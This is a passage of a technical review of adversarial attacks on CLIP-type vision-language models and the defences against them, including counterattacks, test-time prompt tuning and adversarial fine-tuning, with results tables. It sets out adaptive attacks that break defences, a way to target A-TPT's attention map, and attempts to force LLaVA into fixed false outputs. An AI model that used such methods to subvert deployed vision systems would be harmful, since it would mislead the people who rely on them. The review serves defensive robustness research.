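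Several recent defences for CLIP-type models need neither training nor examples of the attack. One family fights the perturbation with another perturbation. As Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, the original method, Test-Time Counterattack (TTC), takes the incoming picture $x'$ and searches for a small change that moves its vector as far as possible:

$$\delta_{ca}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_{ca}}\ \|f(x'+\delta)-f(x')\|_2$$

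The search uses a few steps of PGD, the same procedure as the attack. If an attacker has pushed the picture into a region of the embedding space where CLIP gives the wrong answer, the counterattack may push it out. TTC first adds random noise to the picture and uses how its embedding moves to decide whether a counterattack is needed.

The formula's weakness is that it rewards distance in any direction. Su and Balogh point out that a vector can move away from the false position without moving towards the correct meaning.

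Jiang and colleagues' successor, Directional Orthogonal Counterattack (DOC), explores more directions. At each step, it adds a random component at right angles to the gradient, and it carries over part of the previous step's movement. It also replaces TTC's yes-or-no decision with a weight that depends on how much the vector turns when noise is added. (The paper's explanation and formula disagree about whether a large turn should strengthen or weaken the counterattack.)

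Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, found that TTC copes well only with weak attacks. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, CLIP with TTC classified 78.8% of pictures correctly after a one-step attack at 1/255, but only 26.3% after a 100-step attack at 4/255. Their method, Multi-view guided Adaptive Counterattack (MAC), scored 82.0% and 80.6%. It works as follows:

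1. It makes a slightly altered copy of the picture, for example by rotating or blurring it, and keeps the original as well.
2. It computes a counterattack for each of the two views.
3. It alters each view again and measures how far the vector moves relative to its length. This "corruption degree" $d$ was higher, on average, for more strongly attacked pictures.
4. It multiplies each counterattack by the weight $\sigma((d-0.7)/0.01)$, where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.
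5. It averages the two views' similarities to each class sentence and picks the best match.

Kim and Um's "soft" weighting is nearly binary. A view with $d=0.65$ gets a weight of 0.007, and one with $d=0.75$ gets 0.993.

The table gives percent accuracy on attacked pictures, then on clean ones. The attacks on TTC and DOC took 10 steps and those on MAC took 100, all at 4/255. Undefended CLIP scored almost zero on attacked pictures.

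| Dataset | TTC | DOC | MAC | CLIP, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 25.9 / 60.7 | 46.5 / 74.1 | 68.0 / 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Flowers | 13.8 / 63.2 | 28.0 / 64.5 | 45.6 / 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Car models | 12.7 / 41.5 | 24.6 / 48.5 | 38.2 / 58.4 | 58.8 |
| Aircraft | 7.8 / 16.0 | 11.2 / 18.2 | 15.5 / 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Textures | 11.9 / 36.1 | 19.7 / 36.4 | 32.9 / 41.7 | 42.1 |

MAC recovers most of CLIP's accuracy on pet breeds and hardly affects clean pictures. It is also fast, taking 0.14 seconds per picture in Kim and Um's tests. But these results are for class labels, and none of these papers tested whether the defended model still gets the colour of an animal's coat right.

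#### When attacked pictures score higher than clean ones

Su and Balogh's method, ATAC, corrects the vector directly and leaves the pixels alone. It flips the picture and rotates it by four different angles, which weakens the attack, and computes a vector for each of the five results $x_i$. The average movement away from the attacked picture serves as an estimate of the way back:

$$f^*=f(x')+7\,\bar d,\qquad \bar d=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(f(x_i)-f(x')\big)$$

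ATAC makes this correction only if the five movements point in similar directions, which is typical of attacked pictures. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would move the vector away from the five views.)

ATAC's results look too good. Averaged over 13 datasets, it classified 80.9% of attacked pictures correctly, but only about 60% of clean ones. It also did better on attacked pictures of flowers (85.7% attacked, 64.3% clean) and aircraft (50.0% attacked, 19.7% clean). No defence can recover more information than the original picture contained, so the extra accuracy must come from the attack.

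Su and Balogh attribute this to a flaw in untargeted attacks. A likely explanation is that such an attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, pushing the picture away from that label's sentence. Reversing the push then reveals the label, even if CLIP would have got the clean picture wrong. With invented similarities for two bird species, it could go like this:

| Picture | Correct species | Wrong species |
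|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Attacked | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Average of the five views | 0.22 | 0.325 |
| After ATAC's correction | 0.34 | 0.295 |

The correction adds seven times the recovery seen in the views, so it overshoots and turns CLIP's original mistake into a correct answer. A targeted attack that pulls a red coat towards "blue" would mainly reveal the attacker's answer, and moving away from "blue" doesn't necessarily lead to "red". Su and Balogh report that ATAC still beats other defences when the attack lacks this flaw, but the 80.9% is weak evidence of how well it would handle a targeted attack on an attribute.

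### Protecting the parts that matter

Many test-time defences average over altered copies of the picture, which can make fine-grained recognition worse. If two dog breeds differ mainly in the shape of their ears, a copy that crops or distorts the ears makes the average less reliable. Hai, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness*, therefore designed attention-guided test-time prompt tuning (A-TPT) to find the parts of an attacked picture that distinguish one class from another and leave them mostly intact.

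A-TPT builds on test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the words before each class name, such as "a photo of a", separately for every picture. With no correct label to learn from, the adjustment aims at confidence. It minimises the entropy

$$-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\sum_c p_c(x_i)\log p_c(x_i)$$

where $p_c(x_i)$ is the probability of class $c$ for altered copy $x_i$, and $B$ contains the copies on which CLIP is already most confident. Entropy is low when one class gets nearly all the probability.

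For each picture, A-TPT takes five steps:

1. It makes 64 basic copies by flipping and cropping, and computes an attention map for each, which estimates how much every patch contributes to the classification.
2. It mixes each basic copy with a heavily distorted version. In the 20% of the picture with the highest attention, it keeps more of the basic copy. Elsewhere it lets more of the distortion in.
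3. It selects the 10% of copies with the lowest entropy.
4. It adjusts the prompt with one gradient step on those copies.
5. It combines their predictions, giving more weight to copies with smooth attention maps.

It then resets the prompt for the next picture.

#### Finding the parts under attack

Everything depends on the attention map. The usual method multiplies each attention weight in the encoder by its own gradient, which measures how much that weight affects the score of a class. Hai and colleagues found that attacks scatter isolated peaks over the resulting map. They therefore compute one weight per patch instead:

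$$W_j\propto\max\big(0,\ \langle T_j,\nabla_{T_j}S\rangle\big)$$

Here $T_j$ is the vector for patch $j$ as it enters a layer, and $S$ is the class score. Summing the contributions of the hundreds of numbers in each patch vector should make the result less erratic than treating every attention weight separately. A-TPT then multiplies the attention that each patch receives by $W_j$, and uses only the last two layers to reduce noise from earlier ones.

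In the final step, A-TPT measures smoothness by total variation (TV), the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring patches. For a row of four patches, the attention map (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) has a TV of 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, while (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) has a TV of 1.5. The weights are proportional to $e^{-TV}$, so the copy with the first map would get 62% of the vote and the other 38%. The idea is that a real object covers neighbouring patches, so a scattered map suggests background or a corrupted view.

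The ablation supports the emphasis on the map. It measures average accuracy on eight datasets after a 100-step attack at 4/255, using a CLIP encoder with 16×16-pixel patches.

| Version | Attacked | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt tuning with equal votes | 31.8 | 58.4 |
| Protected regions and weighted votes, usual attention map | 32.3 | 59.1 |
| New map with weighted votes | 38.1 | 62.4 |
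| New map with protected regions | 41.6 | 62.7 |
| All parts | 45.7 | 63.0 |

Protecting regions and weighting votes gained half a point with the usual map and 13.9 points with the new one. R-TPT, an earlier prompt-tuning defence that alters copies without regard to their content, scored 39.9% on attacked pictures and 61.1% on clean ones. A-TPT also beat unprotected CLIP by 1.6 points on clean pictures, though not on aircraft.

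The lead over R-TPT was only half a point on ImageNet, a general dataset. This fits the idea that protecting small parts matters most for fine distinctions, but Hai and colleagues ran the ImageNet comparison with a different encoder and a much weaker attack.

MAC seems slightly more robust than A-TPT. With the encoder both papers used (32-by-32-pixel patches), MAC averaged 42.6% on A-TPT's eight datasets and A-TPT averaged 40.3%. R-TPT scored about the same in both papers (36.0% and 35.3%), so the tests were probably about equally hard. A-TPT did better on clean pictures, but it is slower. Using 16 copies of each picture instead of 64 cut its time per picture from 2.71 seconds to 0.53 and lowered its accuracy on attacked pet pictures only from 70.5% to 69.8%.

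#### Would it protect an attribute?

A-TPT's strategy could be a weakness against an attack on a single attribute. If the attacker concentrates the perturbation on a pair of shoes, and the attention map correctly highlights the shoes, A-TPT will preserve the pixels the attacker changed, whereas random distortion would disturb them. Hai and colleagues attacked the class label with perturbations over the whole picture, so their results don't show whether this happens.

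The map is also computed from the score of one class, and at test time the defender doesn't know which class is correct. Hai and colleagues themselves show that an attack can push the correct label out of CLIP's top predictions. A map computed for the wrong breed of dog may still highlight the dog's head, because that is where breeds differ, but if an attack makes the model see a backpack that isn't there, the map for "carrying a backpack" might highlight almost anything.

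These methods also have practical limits. Prompt tuning needs a list of candidate sentences, which attribute recognisers such as PromptPAR have but re-id systems don't. ATAC corrects only the single vector for the whole image, so it wouldn't repair the patch features that LLaVA passes to its language model. Counterattacks change the pixels, so they could protect any system that uses the encoder. But TTC, DOC and MAC all choose the change by its effect on the whole-image vector, so they may not repair the patch features either.

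### Attackers who know the defence

In most of these tests, the attacker computed the perturbation against the undefended model and only then did the researchers switch on the defence. Kim and Um state that they attacked the frozen CLIP model directly. An attacker who knows about the defence would include it in the computation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_r\big[\mathcal L\big(h(g_r(x+\delta))\big)\big]$$

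Here $g_r$ is the defence with its random choices $r$, $h$ is the rest of the model, and $\mathcal L$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise. For a random defence, the attacker averages over several draws of $r$. Rounding steps, as in JPEG, have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the standard method is to run the real defence forwards and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

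When Kim and Um used this technique against MAC, MAC's average accuracy on attacked pictures fell from 45.2% to 17.5%. More than half of its apparent robustness therefore depended on the attacker not knowing about it, and a better adaptive attack might lower its accuracy further.

They present MAC's 17.5% as a success because TTC scored only 2.4% against the same perturbations. But R-TPT scored 36.2%, about twice MAC's score. Neither comparison is fair, since the perturbations were computed to defeat MAC. Ranking the defences would require attacking each with perturbations designed for it.

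The other defences have had less scrutiny. Su and Balogh report that ATAC retains some robustness against adaptive attacks. Jiang and colleagues warn that test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to circumvent them, but their main experiments with DOC use only standard attacks. Cao and colleagues call their tests of IPGA-R "defense-aware", but they describe no change to the attack. The low success rates after JPEG and DiffPure therefore show how well these defences work against an attack that hasn't been adapted to them. Adding JPEG compression to each of IPGA-R's 200 steps would be a simple first test of an adapted attack.

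Bian and colleagues didn't adapt AP-Attack either, but that matters less because the attack already succeeds against JPEG and randomisation. For ASL-PAR, an attacker could treat Kong and colleagues' filter as one more layer of PromptPAR and train a new pattern through it. The defender could then retrain the filter on the new pattern, and so on, with no guarantee that the defender would win.

Hai and colleagues tested A-TPT against four standard attacks, but not against one that takes account of its attention map. Their proof that the map is stable shows that a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes a patch's contribution by at most $L\varepsilon$, where the constant $L$ limits how steeply the contribution can change. But the proof assumes that $L$ exists and doesn't show that it is small. If $L$ is large, a perturbation of 4/255 could still change the map substantially.

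An attacker could target the map directly by adding a loss term that shifts attention from the shoes to the pavement. A-TPT would then protect the pavement and distort the shoes in all 64 copies. The attacker would have to keep the false map smooth, since A-TPT gives scattered maps less weight, but a map focused on a patch of pavement would be as smooth as one focused on the shoes.

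## Can a model be trained to resist attribute attacks?

The defences that clean pictures on arrival leave the model itself as easy to fool as before. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the model instead, by training CLIP's image encoder further on attacked pictures while the text encoder stays frozen. The methods use different losses $\mathcal L$, but they all solve a problem of the form

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

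For the maximum, the attacker uses a few steps of PGD to search for the perturbation of each training picture that raises the loss most. For the minimum, the defender adjusts the encoder's weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. If a perturbation can make the model mistake a red coat for a blue one without raising the loss, this training does nothing to prevent it.

### TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE

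Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA). Its loss is low when the attacked picture still matches the sentence for its class, such as "a photo of a dog", better than the sentences for other classes:

$$\mathcal L_{TeCoA}=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),t_y)/T)}{\sum_c\exp(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),t_c)/T)}$$

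Accuracy on attacked pictures rose by an average of 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets, but accuracy on clean pictures fell, especially for classes outside the training set. Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons. The training loss involves only the training classes, so a picture's matches with all other sentences can drift. Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, so the length can change freely during training, even though generative VLMs such as LLaVA depend on it.

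In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to limit the drift with a method called PMG-AFT. They added one training term that keeps the new model's predictions close to those of the original CLIP, and another that keeps its predictions for attacked and clean pictures close together. In their tests at 1/255, CLIP classified 60.0% of clean pictures correctly and TeCoA 47.0%. Adding the first term raised TeCoA's clean accuracy to 58.3%, but raised its accuracy under attack only from 27.0% to 28.4%. Adding the second raised accuracy under attack to 32.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%.

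Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, uses no text or labels. It keeps the attacked picture's vector close to the one that the original CLIP, $f_0$, gives the clean picture:

$$\mathcal L_{FARE}=\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

Two passes over ImageNet are enough to train the new encoder, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. The new encoder gives clean images roughly the same vectors as the original did, so a developer can put it into an existing generative VLM without retraining the rest.

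*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compared the three methods on 16 datasets at 2/255, after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The table gives percent accuracy on clean pictures, then on attacked ones.

| Encoder | Average | Everyday objects | Pet breeds | Flowers | Car models | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
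| CLIP | 65.6 / 0.4 | 97.3 / 0.1 | 87.3 / 0.1 | 66.2 / 0.6 | 58.6 / 0.5 | 19.2 / 0.6 |
| TeCoA | 49.2 / 26.3 | 90.2 / 69.2 | 75.2 / 38.2 | 42.9 / 16.8 | 25.3 / 6.1 | 11.3 / 2.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.1 / 32.0 | 93.3 / 76.8 | 79.5 / 52.1 | 45.2 / 18.1 | 32.8 / 9.3 | 12.5 / 3.2 |
| FARE | 57.1 / 29.3 | 93.8 / 74.4 | 83.2 / 44.7 | 52.2 / 16.5 | 48.7 / 9.0 | 14.9 / 2.9 |

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy most on fine distinctions. TeCoA keeps 93% of CLIP's clean accuracy on everyday objects but only 43% on car models. ImageNet has only a few broad car categories, so training on its class names does little to preserve the details that distinguish one car model from another. FARE preserves those details much better on clean images, but its accuracy on car models is still only 9% under attack.

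### Why a class name doesn't protect a colour

In the earlier toy example, an attack on the colour of a red coat moves the picture's vector from (0.8, 0.6, 0) to (0.8, 0, 0.6). If the training classes are "a person" at (1, 0, 0) and "a dog" at (−1, 0, 0), both scores stay the same. TeCoA's loss therefore doesn't change, and its training doesn't penalize the attack. FARE's loss rises from 0 to 0.72.

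Cui and colleagues work out the general case for methods that match the original model's predictions. If Δ is a small change in the normalised image vector and $p_i$ is the original probability of class $i$, the penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1}{4T^2}\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\langle t_i-t_j,\ \Delta\rangle^2$$

The training loss penalizes movement of the image embedding only along the difference between two class sentences, and only if the original model gave both classes a meaningful probability. Class names do cover some attributes by accident. "Red fox" and "grey fox" are both ImageNet classes, so training on them should protect recognition of a fox's colour to some extent. It's much less clear that this would help the model recognize the colour of a coat.

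FARE penalises movement in every direction equally, including the one from "red coat" to "blue coat". If $u$ and $u'$ are the normalised vectors for the clean picture in the original CLIP and the attacked picture in the new encoder, then for any two sentences

$$|\langle u'-u,\ t_{red}-t_{blue}\rangle|\ \le\ \|u'-u\|\,\|t_{red}-t_{blue}\|$$

So a small enough shift would protect every attribute that the original CLIP recognises clearly, without anyone having to name it, but FARE's shifts are larger than that. Cui and colleagues measured an average squared distance of 0.194 under attack, which is a typical distance of about 0.44. If the two coat sentences were 0.4 apart, the attack could change the lead of "red" over "blue" by up to 0.18, and a lead of 0.05 is enough for a confident answer. Most of the distance comes from the fine-tuning itself, since the average squared distance is already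 0.161 for clean pictures.

The inequality doesn't guarantee robustness either, because PGD may not find the worst perturbation. Even when the training loss is low, another perturbation within the budget could still make the model label the coat blue.

### Several descriptions for each class

A richer set of sentences is an obvious way to cover more directions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, began by checking how far an attack on "a photo of a [class]" carries over to other descriptions of the same class. On six kinds of animal, every attack lowered the picture's similarity to the class sentence. Only 64.8% lowered its similarity to descriptions written by a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill", and only 28.6% did so when the comparison used separate crops of the picture. Some attacked pictures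 matched the descriptions better than the clean ones did. (These figures count drops in similarity, not wrong answers.)

They concluded that training against a single sentence uses attacks that are too narrow. Their method, SAFT, works as follows:

1. A language model writes several descriptions of each class. The main version, SAFT-L, uses answers to the question "What does a [class] look like?". Another version, SAFT-M, shows GPT-4o-mini five pictures of the class and also asks what distinguishes it from other objects.
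2. CLIP's text encoder compares each description with the class name, and SAFT keeps the five most similar. This should remove false descriptions, such as a dog with wings.
3. PGD looks for the perturbation that most lowers the picture's average similarity to the five descriptions.
4. Training adjusts the image encoder to raise that average again on the attacked picture.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues built SAFT on the loss of an earlier defence, TGA-ZSR, which also keeps CLIP's attention map for the class steady under attack, so comparing the two is the best guide to what the descriptions add. The table gives accuracy after training on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, again with clean pictures first. The attack took 100 steps at 1/255.

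| Method | Average | Pet breeds | Flowers | Car models | Aircraft | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.1 / 26.0 | 61.8 / 34.4 | 34.1 / 19.1 | 22.2 / 8.7 | 6.4 / 1.9 | 24.8 / 16.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 37.4 / 27.5 | 54.3 / 35.6 | 24.1 / 15.7 | 10.8 / 5.5 | 3.8 / 1.9 | 18.3 / 12.9 |
| FARE | 58.7 / 17.9 | 81.5 / 24.6 | 57.1 / 15.5 | 44.4 / 4.4 | 14.2 / 0.8 | 36.3 / 11.0 |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6 / 31.5 | 75.5 / 42.3 | 47.5 / 25.5 | 36.3 / 12.9 | 12.0 / 3.5 | 29.9 / 18.5 |
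| SAFT-L | 55.3 / 35.4 | 77.9 / 46.1 | 49.0 / 30.2 | 35.2 / 15.9 | 13.4 / 4.5 | 30.1 / 20.7 |

SAFT-L is the most robust on all five fine-grained datasets, beating TGA-ZSR by 1 to 5 points. Rankings of the older methods depend heavily on who runs the test. PMG-AFT has lower clean accuracy than TeCoA here but clearly higher clean accuracy in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who also trained on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255.

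#### How solid is the gain?

Zhang and colleagues didn't test their new attack against TeCoA, FARE or PMG-AFT, so we don't know how well those earlier defences resist it. The closest test used 12 wordings of the class sentence that SAFT-L had not been trained on, such as "a tattoo of the [class]". SAFT-L beat TGA-ZSR by 5 to 7 points on three datasets, but every wording still named the class.

SAFT-L's average lead also shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.2 under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. On pet breeds, SAFT-L does worse than TGA-ZSR under this attack, scoring 36.1% against 39.5%.

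Accuracy under attack varied unevenly with the number of descriptions. Averaged over four datasets, it was 50.3% with one description, 43.9% with three, 53.2% with five and 45.1% with ten. TGA-ZSR, the method SAFT builds on, scored 47.1% on the same datasets, better than half of the ten settings tested. Zhang and colleagues chose five descriptions based on this test, which included datasets from the main comparison. If covering more meanings made the encoder robust, one would expect accuracy to rise more steadily as descriptions were added.

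SAFT-L, which uses a larger CLIP model, has a reported 10-point lead over FARE under attack. But its scores on pets, flowers and everyday objects are identical to two decimal places with and without the attack. This is probably a copying error, since the printed average is also about 2 points lower than the average of the printed scores.

The perturbation budget is a bigger problem for defending attributes. AP-Attack, IPGA-R and *ADVEDM* all used 8/255, eight times SAFT's training budget. At only 4/255, SAFT-L's average accuracy falls to 8.7%, with 1.1% on flowers, 0.1% on car models and 0% on aircraft. Training with a larger budget helps but lowers clean accuracy further. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, TeCoA's clean accuracy fell from 56.3% with training at 1/255 to 37.5% at 4/255.

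### An average of descriptions is still one direction

Suppose a language model describes a painted bunting as a bird with a red breast and a bird with a purple crown. SAFT doesn't protect these two descriptions separately. If all the text vectors $t^{(k)}$ have length 1 and $u'$ is again the attacked picture's normalised vector, then

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle u',\ t^{(k)}\rangle=\langle u',\ \bar t\,\rangle,\qquad \bar t=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}t^{(k)}$$

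The five descriptions are equivalent to a single text vector $\bar t$, so SAFT protects only one direction per class. An attack that lowers the match with "red breast" by 0.1 and raises the match with "purple crown" by 0.1 leaves the average unchanged, so SAFT's training doesn't teach the model to resist it. The vector $\bar t$ may well be a better summary of the class than "a photo of a painted bunting", which would explain the higher accuracy.

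The descriptions also apply to every picture of a class, so they can include a bunting's red breast, which all adult males have, but not the colour of a coat, which varies from person to person. The attributes that matter most in re-identification and pedestrian recognition are those that vary within the class "person". The filter may narrow the coverage further, since it favours descriptions that CLIP scores as similar to the class name, so a plain synonym would pass more easily than an unusual detail.

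*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) avoids the problem of shared descriptions by giving each picture its own caption. Its method, QT-AFT, combines FARE's loss with a contrastive loss on captions of about 50 words. QT-AFT scored 25.8% under attack at 4/255, averaged over 16 datasets, compared with 22.4% for FARE and 23.3% for a version that used class names instead of captions.

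They also retrained the model on captions with certain kinds of words removed, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to a test of attributes. Without adjectives and adverbs, accuracy under attack fell to 24.3%, and Waseda and colleagues conclude that words for properties such as colour and shape make the encoder more robust. However, training on captions reduced to nouns, which also have no adjectives, gave 25.6%, so the missing adjectives can't fully explain the drop.

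Removing the nouns from the training captions raised accuracy on textures, whose labels are adjectives, from 14.6% to 20.8%. This suggests that the words used in training determine what the encoder learns to protect, but the result may rest on very few pictures. The paper describes samples of 1,000 pictures per dataset, yet in the experiments that vary the captions, every texture score for QT-AFT is a multiple of 1/96. If the test used only 96 pictures, the improvement amounts to six more pictures classified correctly.

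Training on captions also shares a weakness with CLIP's original training, because the contrastive loss rarely includes a wrong caption that differs from the correct one in only one attribute, such as the colour of a coat.

More varied text seems to make robustness less specific to one dataset. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes adversarial fine-tuning on captioned pictures from the web. At 1/255, PMG-AFT scored 39.4% on ImageNet, its own training set, against 31.2% for the web-trained encoder. The web-trained encoder did slightly better on all four other datasets with ImageNet's classes. Pairing ImageNet's pictures with richer text also helped, but less than using the web pairs.

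### Robust encoders inside generative VLMs

A generative VLM can answer questions about any attribute, so it is a better test of what a robust encoder protects. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with TeCoA and FARE encoders, changing nothing else. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, and an F1 score for questions about whether an object is present in a clean picture. The budget after each encoder's name is the one used in training.

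| Encoder | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked at 4/255 | Object presence, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.5 | 0.0 | 84.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 72.2 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 80.8 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 76.3 |

They also tried to make LLaVA output one of six fixed sentences, such as a piece of false financial advice. With the ordinary encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at 4/255. With either encoder trained at 4/255, none succeeded, even after 10,000 steps. This doesn't mean that details are safe, because an attack on the same FARE encoder that only had to make answers wrong removed more than half of the correct ones. Changing "red" to "blue" is probably closer to making an answer wrong than to forcing an unrelated sentence.

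Robust encoders can lose attributes even without an attack. LLaVA described a train as yellow and blue with the ordinary encoder, but mentioned only yellow with either robust encoder. With a robust encoder, it also described two horses in the snow as one. These are only examples, but they are consistent with the lower scores on clean pictures.

Replacing the encoder blocks the easiest route for an attacker. Pictures perturbed against LLaVA with the ordinary encoder had almost no effect on LLaVA with a robust one. IPGA-R worked best when the surrogate and the victim shared an encoder, so changing the encoder might stop perturbations that attackers have already computed. But FARE's weights are public, so an attacker could compute new perturbations against them.

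An encoder's resistance to attacks on class labels is a poor guide to how well it protects answers. Cui and colleagues tested LLaVA with several more encoders, including AGFT, which trains on a softened version of CLIP's original predictions. AGFT was 1.8 points better than FARE at classifying attacked pictures, but LLaVA answered 39.5% of attacked questions correctly with AGFT and 50.7% with FARE. This would be expected if matching predictions protects only differences between classes, though AGFT may also have changed the length of the vectors. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) likewise describes TeCoA as harmful to generative VLMs and FARE as nearly harmless on clean pictures.

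VQAv2 includes questions about colour, but both groups report a single score for all questions. Their main experiments did not test any of these defences against an attack on one named attribute, so there is no measurement of how often a model with a robust encoder still recognises a red coat as red under such an attack.

### Training for the attribute itself

Labels for separate attributes would allow a more direct loss. Let $g$ be a group of alternatives, such as the possible colours of a coat, with $y_g$ the correct one. The training problem could be

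$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_g\ -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),t_{y_g})/T)}{\sum_{v\in g}\exp(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),t_v)/T)}\Big]$$

In the toy example, this loss rises sharply when the coat turns blue, because "blue coat" is now one of the wrong answers. Using the worst group instead of the average also prevents a good score for shoes from hiding a bad one for coats. Pedestrian datasets already have suitable labels. The weak point is that the text encoder binds attributes to objects poorly, so training might protect the model's recognition that the picture contains red, but not that the coat is red.

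Cui and colleagues' method, TRAG, could avoid the need for labels. It makes small changes to the word vectors in a class name, records the directions in which the sentence vector moves, and penalises the image vector more for drifting in those directions. A developer could replace the training class names with phrases such as "red coat" and "leather shoes". TRAG had the best average accuracy in their comparison, 59.6% on clean pictures and 35.1% on attacked ones. But randomly reassigning the directions to other class names lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.3 points, so the meaning of each direction seems to matter little for classes. It might matter more for attributes, where the differences are smaller.

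Class sentences don't help in re-identification, but FARE doesn't need them, so a developer could apply it directly to a re-id encoder such as CLIP-ReID's. It would keep the whole vector steady, including whatever it records about coats, shoes and hair. The adversarially trained re-id model that Bian and colleagues attacked still lost 44% of its mAP to AP-Attack, so FARE would have to work considerably better at 8/255. The encoder would also have to keep telling similar people apart on clean pictures, and the losses on car models suggest this would be difficult.
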